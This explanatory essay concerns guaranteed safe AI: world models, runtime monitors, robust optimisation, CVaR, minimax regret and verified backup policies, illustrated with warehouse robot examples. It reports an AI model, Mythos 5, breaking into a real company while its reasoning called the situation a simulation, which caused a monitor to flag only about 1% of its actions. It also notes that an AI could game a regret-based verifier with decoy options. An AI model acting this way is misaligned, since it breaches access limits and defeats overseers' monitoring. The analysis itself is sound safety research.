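Critics of guaranteed safe AI object that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that this objection applies to every safety method, because all of them rely on beliefs about the world that could be wrong. They argue that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. They add that an AI system that could reliably carry out complicated plans would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible.

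The first reply is right that explicit assumptions can be checked. An engineer can test the claim "These machines cannot reach the internet" in minutes, and Anthropic acknowledges that validating every internet path beforehand would have helped to expose the problem. But the prompts did state this assumption, which was false in all four incidents, and stating it did not help until someone checked it.

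Omissions are harder to inspect because a reviewer has to notice what is missing. A model that leaves out forklifts has no line saying that there are none. The reply leaves out an advantage of testing here. A robot on trial in a real warehouse encounters forklifts even if nobody thought of them. Because trials don't depend on a complete list of hazards, they can reveal gaps in a model that a proof would inherit, though their results still depend on conditions staying the same.

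The argument from capable AI is weaker. A system can carry out a plan with an accurate model of only the things the plan depends on, but verifying that the plan is safe requires an accurate model of everything it might damage. Mythos 5 modeled software packages well enough to break into a real company, even as its output repeatedly described the situation as a simulation.

Dalrymple and colleagues also want engineers to be able to monitor a world model's assumptions while the system runs. In their self-driving car example, monitors check whether the assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system takes over, which relies on weaker assumptions and has to meet only a smaller set of core safety rules. Anthropic has since introduced monitors that halt a test when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet.

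Such a monitor needs evidence that doesn't come from the system it is checking. Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors, which reviews records after the fact, on the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%.

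## How much usefulness does caution cost, and how can it be recovered?

A cautious verifier makes a system less useful in two ways. It refuses some actions that would have been safe, and the system loses performance by doing something more cautious instead.

Suppose again that 100,000 warehouses have the same logs and that each robot requests the shortcut once. A worst-case check refuses every request because of model C. In 99,000 of the warehouses, model A or B is true and the shortcut would have met the limit of 0.02. If the detour is harmless but takes 40 seconds longer, the refusals add about 1,100 hours of robot time and prevent about 380 accidents, which is roughly three hours for each accident prevented. Most people would accept that delay, but they might not for a hospital robot carrying blood, where a delay can itself cause harm.

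### How large is the cost?

Bertsimas and Sim (2004) called this loss of usefulness "the price of robustness". A full worst-case analysis assumes that every unknown quantity takes its worst value at once. They proposed limiting how many are assumed to do so.

For example, a robot crosses several aisles on each round. Each normal aisle adds 0.001 to the probability of harm, and each bad one adds 0.003. The limit on the probability of harm for the whole round is 0.02. The last column of the table assumes that each aisle is bad with probability 0.1, independently of the others.

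| Bad aisles the verifier allows for | Aisles the robot may cross | Chance of more bad aisles than that |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 88% |
| Up to 3 | 14 | 4.4% |
| Up to 5 | 10 | 0.015% |
| All | 6 | 0 |

Allowing for five bad aisles instead of all of them raises the number of crossings from six to ten, but the bound then has a 0.015% chance of failing. That chance is part of η, because the true environment is outside the set when the bound fails. The chance rises to 10% if a single cause, such as wet weather, makes all the aisles bad together.

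*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) describes a similar pattern more generally. As the uncertainty set grows, the solutions trace a nearly optimal frontier between performance and robustness. In some problems, gaining robustness means giving up a lot of performance everywhere along this frontier. The paper suggests adding "hedging instruments", extra options that directly reduce the effect of model errors. In a warehouse, a speed limiter that the robot uses only near people might do this.

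Some caution can improve performance if the estimated model is wrong. *Offline Reinforcement Learning via Inverse Optimization* (2025) tested controllers trained on recorded data with uncertainty sets of different radii. With a very small radius, the robust controller behaved like the ordinary one. As the radius grew, its average running cost fell steadily until the radius reached its best value. At that radius, its median result beat that of a comparison controller with full information, but its results varied much more. The radius that minimizes average running cost may still be too small to guarantee safety.

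With a much larger set, the losses can be severe. In the exploding-bandit game, the guardrail with the smallest α blocked almost everything.

Engineers can also mix the two goals. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) does this for language models trained on human feedback, where a learned reward model scores the answers and may score them wrongly. The method maximises a weighted mix of the reward under the main reward model and the worst reward in an uncertainty set. For the shortcut, a mix with 95% of the weight on model A gives a harm probability of

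0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.2 ≈ 0.011,

and the verifier permits it. This is the upper probability for a credal set in which model A has a weight of at least 0.95. But the posterior gives model A only 0.90, and with that figure the mix is 0.0209, which is over the limit. The weight in the mix is therefore an assumption that engineers have to defend, and they can't treat it as a setting to adjust until the robot is useful.

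### When the verifier permits nothing

Suppose the uncertainty set also includes a model D, in which the warehouse roof is about to collapse and will injure someone with probability 0.5 whatever the robot does. Then λ is at least 0.5 for every action, so the verifier rejects them all, including standing still. The robot still has to do something, and if it stands still by default, it does so without a certificate. Deleting model D would make the robot useful again, but the engineers first need evidence against the model, such as from a roof inspection.

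Some critics expect guaranteed safe AI to end up in this position. In an online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, one critic gives the example of zero-days, security flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. If the world model can't tell code with a zero-day from safe code, a cautious verifier has to block all code. The critic concludes that caution gains little, because most of the difficulty is in predicting the world at all. A model that could recognise zero-days would probably need to be almost as intelligent as the AI system under test.

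A defender replies that the world model has to predict only the variables in the safety specification, just as engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling the Earth's climate. The critic answers that those variables may depend on almost anything else. Who is right depends on the specification. Proving that "the system never sends data outside this channel" requires a far smaller model than proving that "the system never harms anyone".

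The defender also points out that a model of the rules of chess is much easier to learn than a policy that plays chess well. A verifier could use such a model to check a player far stronger than itself. This is a good answer to the claim about intelligence, at least where the rules of the environment are simpler than good behaviour in it.

The critic also asks how anyone who is cautious over a million models could ever act. The defender answers that models can differ in their details and still give the same answer about what matters. For example, a randomly chosen building is very unlikely to have any particular floor plan, but it almost certainly has a door. This helps a verifier only if an action is safe under every plausible model.

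A verifier for code can require a proof that rules out certain flaws and reject any program without one, so it doesn't have to recognise every flaw itself. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* cites seL4, an operating-system kernel with a full formal proof, but concedes that such work has taken a great deal of labour. Safe programs are also rejected if they lack a proof, so the usefulness lost to caution depends on how much work it takes to write proofs, which AI systems are reducing.

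The same article gives a biological example. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, a verifier could compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it enter a cell. This avoids simulating a whole body but would also exclude some helpful gene therapies. The article proposes developing antibodies against the flagged proteins and rejecting only the sequences for which no antibody can work. It acknowledges that this is beyond current capabilities.

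### Distributionally robust optimisation

Distributionally robust optimisation chooses the action with the best worst-case average over a set of probability distributions, often a ball around an estimate. Ou and Bi explain that an ordinary robust MDP treats the transition probabilities as unknown numbers, while a distributionally robust MDP treats them as random, with a distribution that is itself uncertain. Statistical information can then limit how much weight the worst models receive. For example, the earlier range limits model C's weight to between 0.002 and 0.10.

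Engineers control the amount of caution by choosing the size of the Kullback–Leibler ball around model A's estimate. The table shows the highest harm probability in balls of different sizes. In the table, a trip through the shortcut is a single event that either causes harm or doesn't.

| Radius | Highest harm probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 |
| 0.001 | 0.0027 |
| 0.01 | 0.0082 |
| 0.041 | 0.02 |
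| 0.1 | 0.037 |
| 0.88 | 0.2 |

The verifier permits the shortcut if the radius is at most 0.041. The radius would have to be 0.88 to include model C's harm probability. The bound holds only if the truth is inside the ball, so a smaller radius lowers λ but raises η, much as discarding the worst sampled warehouses raised ε. If engineers shrink the ball just to get the shortcut approved, the low λ is not evidence that the shortcut is safe.

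The shape of the set also affects how much caution reduces usefulness. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares shapes for the set of possible action values in a state. Suppose two actions are worth 10 and 2 under one model, and 2 and 10 under another. A policy that chooses between them with equal probability earns 6 on average under both models. A box limits each action's value separately, so it allows both to be worth 2 and gives a worst case of 2. The convex hull contains only mixtures of the two models, so it gives the correct worst case of 6. The paper mainly uses an ellipsoid that covers a chosen share of the probability. The ellipsoid accounts for how the values vary together, and a formula gives its worst case directly.

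Some training methods never define the ball explicitly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares three approaches.

| Method | How it makes a policy robust | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Robust Q-learning | Uses the worst case over an explicit set | Exact guarantees only for problems small enough to list in a table |
| Robust adversarial reinforcement learning | Trains an opponent to disturb the system | Any formal certificate |
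| Entropy regularisation | Rewards the policy for staying partly random | Separate control over the size of the ball |

All three can produce a policy for a verifier to check, but a policy trained against a learned opponent still needs a separate proof.

### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average harm probability over the worst share of models, measured by posterior weight. For the worst 10% in the shortcut example, this share consists of model C with a weight of 0.01 and model B with 0.09, so the result is

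(0.01 × 0.2 + 0.09 × 0.01) / 0.10 = 0.029.

| Worst share of models | CVaR | Decision at a limit of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | Refused |
| 5% | 0.048 | Refused |
| 10% | 0.029 | Refused |
| 20% | 0.015 | Permitted |
| 100% (posterior average) | 0.0038 | Permitted |

Unlike the percentile criterion, CVaR depends on how bad the worst models are. If model C made harm certain, the CVaR for the worst 5% would rise from 0.048 to 0.208.

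CVaR can also be interpreted as a credal set. For the worst 20%, it equals the highest average harm possible when any posterior weights can be multiplied by up to five and others reduced to compensate. So the value of 0.015 supports the claim that the average harm probability stays below the limit even if the posterior understates the weight of the dangerous models by a factor of five. Ou and Bi report proofs of similar equivalences between robust MDPs and MDPs with such risk measures.

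The engineers give up any claim about the particular aisle the robot is in, where the harm probability may be 0.2. They still need a posterior, but it can be less accurate than the posterior average requires.

### Minimax regret

Minimax regret compares each action with the best one available under the same model. Suppose a robot's battery is overheating in an aisle. The robot can stay where it is or drive the battery outside, and the engineers don't know whether few or many people are on the way. An action's regret here is its harm probability minus the lowest harm probability of any available action under the same model.

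| Action | Harm, few people | Harm, many people | Highest harm | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.029 |
| Drive outside | 0.001 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.005 |

The robot stays under the worst-case rule and drives outside under minimax regret. If it stays, the engineers can claim that the probability of harm is at most 0.030, whichever model is right. If it drives, they can claim only that staying would have lowered that probability by at most 0.005. If the specification limits the probability of harm to 0.030, driving would violate it when there are many people on the way. Staying meets the limit, but it is 30 times as dangerous as driving when there are few people on the way.

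Halpern and Leung (2012) point out in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* that regret depends on which options are available. Suppose the robot can also wait for a trained worker, with a harm probability of 0 if many people are around and 0.05 if few are. The highest regret is now 0.035 for driving, 0.030 for staying and 0.049 for waiting. The rule switches from driving to staying, although the harm probabilities of both are unchanged. An AI system that proposes its own options could therefore influence the verifier by adding options it doesn't intend to use.

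Halpern and Leung's main contribution is a weighted version that takes evidence into account. In their example, a robot carrying 1,000 cupcakes falls down some stairs. The client will tolerate one broken cupcake but not ten. The fall breaks one if the stairs are ten feet high and ten if they are fifteen feet high. The robot can continue, go back for new cupcakes, or check the damage before deciding, which lowers its payoff. The first two columns of numbers give the payoffs for these choices, and the other columns are calculated from them.

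| Action | Payoff, 1 broken | Payoff, 10 broken | Highest regret | Highest weighted regret after a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 | about 3,850 |
| Go back | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Check | 5,001 | −4,999 | 4,999 | 4,999 |

At first, the worst-case rule picks going back and minimax regret picks checking. A passer-by then reports that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. This is more likely if one cupcake is broken (probability 0.9) than if ten are (about 0.35). But if the robot updates each hypothesis separately, each still gives probability 1 to its own number of broken cupcakes, so the report changes neither choice.

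The weighted version multiplies each regret by the weight of its hypothesis, which is the probability the hypothesis assigned to the report divided by the highest such probability. The hypothesis of one broken cupcake has a weight of 1, and the hypothesis of ten has a weight of about 0.39. With these weights, continuing has the lowest maximum regret. If the data come from a stable source, the weights of wrong hypotheses eventually approach zero, and the rule approaches ordinary expected utility.

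The weights recover usefulness but weaken the claim. The robot still loses 10,000 if ten cupcakes are broken, so a weighted regret of 3,850 isn't a bound on the actual regret. A safety report would have to include the unweighted figures too.

### Comparison with doing nothing

Dalrymple's original Safeguarded AI plan gives an example specification that counts harm to a person only if they would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing. This solves the problem of model D, where the roof may collapse whatever the robot does. Injuries from the collapse no longer count against any action, so the verifier can assess the shortcut by the harm it adds.

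Calculating the added harm of an action requires a world model that describes what would happen to the same people with and without it. If there are many people on the way, driving the overheating battery outside has a harm probability of 0.035, compared with 0.030 for staying. Subtracting gives 0.005, but driving may injure people whom the battery would not have injured in the aisle. The probability of injuring someone who would otherwise have been unharmed is therefore anywhere from 0.005 to 0.035, depending on how the two kinds of accident are related.

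Engineers also can no longer make the claim about total harm, and the baseline can shift. Suppose each action may raise the probability of harm by at most 0.015 compared with stopping at that moment. Ten actions could raise it by 0.15 in total, because each can make stopping more dangerous before the next comparison. Comparing the whole plan with never starting avoids this buildup.

Safe policy improvement applies a related idea to rewards. As Ou and Bi describe it, the goal is to find a policy that does at least as well as the existing one under every model in the set. Finding the best such policy is NP-hard even for rectangular sets, so one practical algorithm keeps the existing policy unless the improvement is large or the model error is small. This helps with safety only if the existing policy is already safe enough.

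### A verified backup policy

Engineers can prove that a simpler backup policy can still take over, rather than prove that a complicated controller is always safe. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a version called the black-box simplex architecture. Before each step, the verifier checks whether the backup could still bring the system to safety if the main controller continued for a short time. If not, the backup takes over while it still can.

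Suppose a robot drives towards a crossing at 2 m/s, and its backup policy is to brake. The engineers know only that braking slows it by 1 m/s² on the slipperiest floor and by 4 m/s² on a dry one. In the worst case, it needs 2 m to stop. The verifier looks ahead two steps of 0.1 seconds, during which the robot travels another 0.4 m, so the backup has to take control 2.4 m before the crossing. On a dry floor, 0.9 m would be enough. Until the backup takes control, the verifier needs no proof about how the main controller chooses its actions.

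The worst-case claim still fully holds here if the braking figures are right and a stopped robot is safe, but the robot brakes 1.5 m too early on dry floors. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so it would need a more elaborate backup with its own proof. In Dalrymple's plan, the backup performs tasks less well in exchange for stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations.

Operators can also limit the guarantee to a fixed period, after which the system has to pass a new check or shut down. Shorter periods are easier to verify but leave less time to finish each new check.

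### Gathering information safely

The robot can sometimes find out which model is right before it does anything dangerous. Suppose it watches the aisle from a safe place at five moments, then takes the shortcut if nobody steps out at any of them and a harmless detour otherwise. If the same model applies throughout and the moments are independent, the harm probabilities for the whole plan are as follows.

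| Model | Nobody steps out five times | Harm on the shortcut | Harm for the whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.951 | 0.001 | 0.0010 |
| B | 0.590 | 0.01 | 0.0059 |
| C | 0.078 | 0.2 | 0.0156 |

The worst case is now 0.0156, so the plan passes even the worst-case check. If model A is true, the robot can use the shortcut on about 95% of its trips. The engineers didn't have to delete model C or assign it a weight. As at the junction, a check that assumes rectangularity would not show this benefit.

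The bound applies only to the plan as a whole. If model C is true, the shortcut still has a harm probability of 0.2, even after five occasions when nobody stepped out.

Ou and Bi also review methods that shrink the uncertainty set as data arrive. A 2013 method by Lim and colleagues assumes that every state-action pair behaves normally until a statistical test shows otherwise. This makes it less conservative than a standard robust MDP, but a warehouse robot using it might injure someone before the test detects a problem. Petrik and Russel's 2019 method uses Bayesian inference to build sets around the combinations of probabilities that affect the policy's value. In experiments, these sets were much tighter than those from non-Bayesian methods, but their guarantee depends on the prior.

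Watching the aisle works because model C predicts both more people and a slippery floor. If the models differed only in how slippery the floor was, the robot couldn't tell which was right by watching, and the engineers would have to test its brakes on the same floor when nobody was there.
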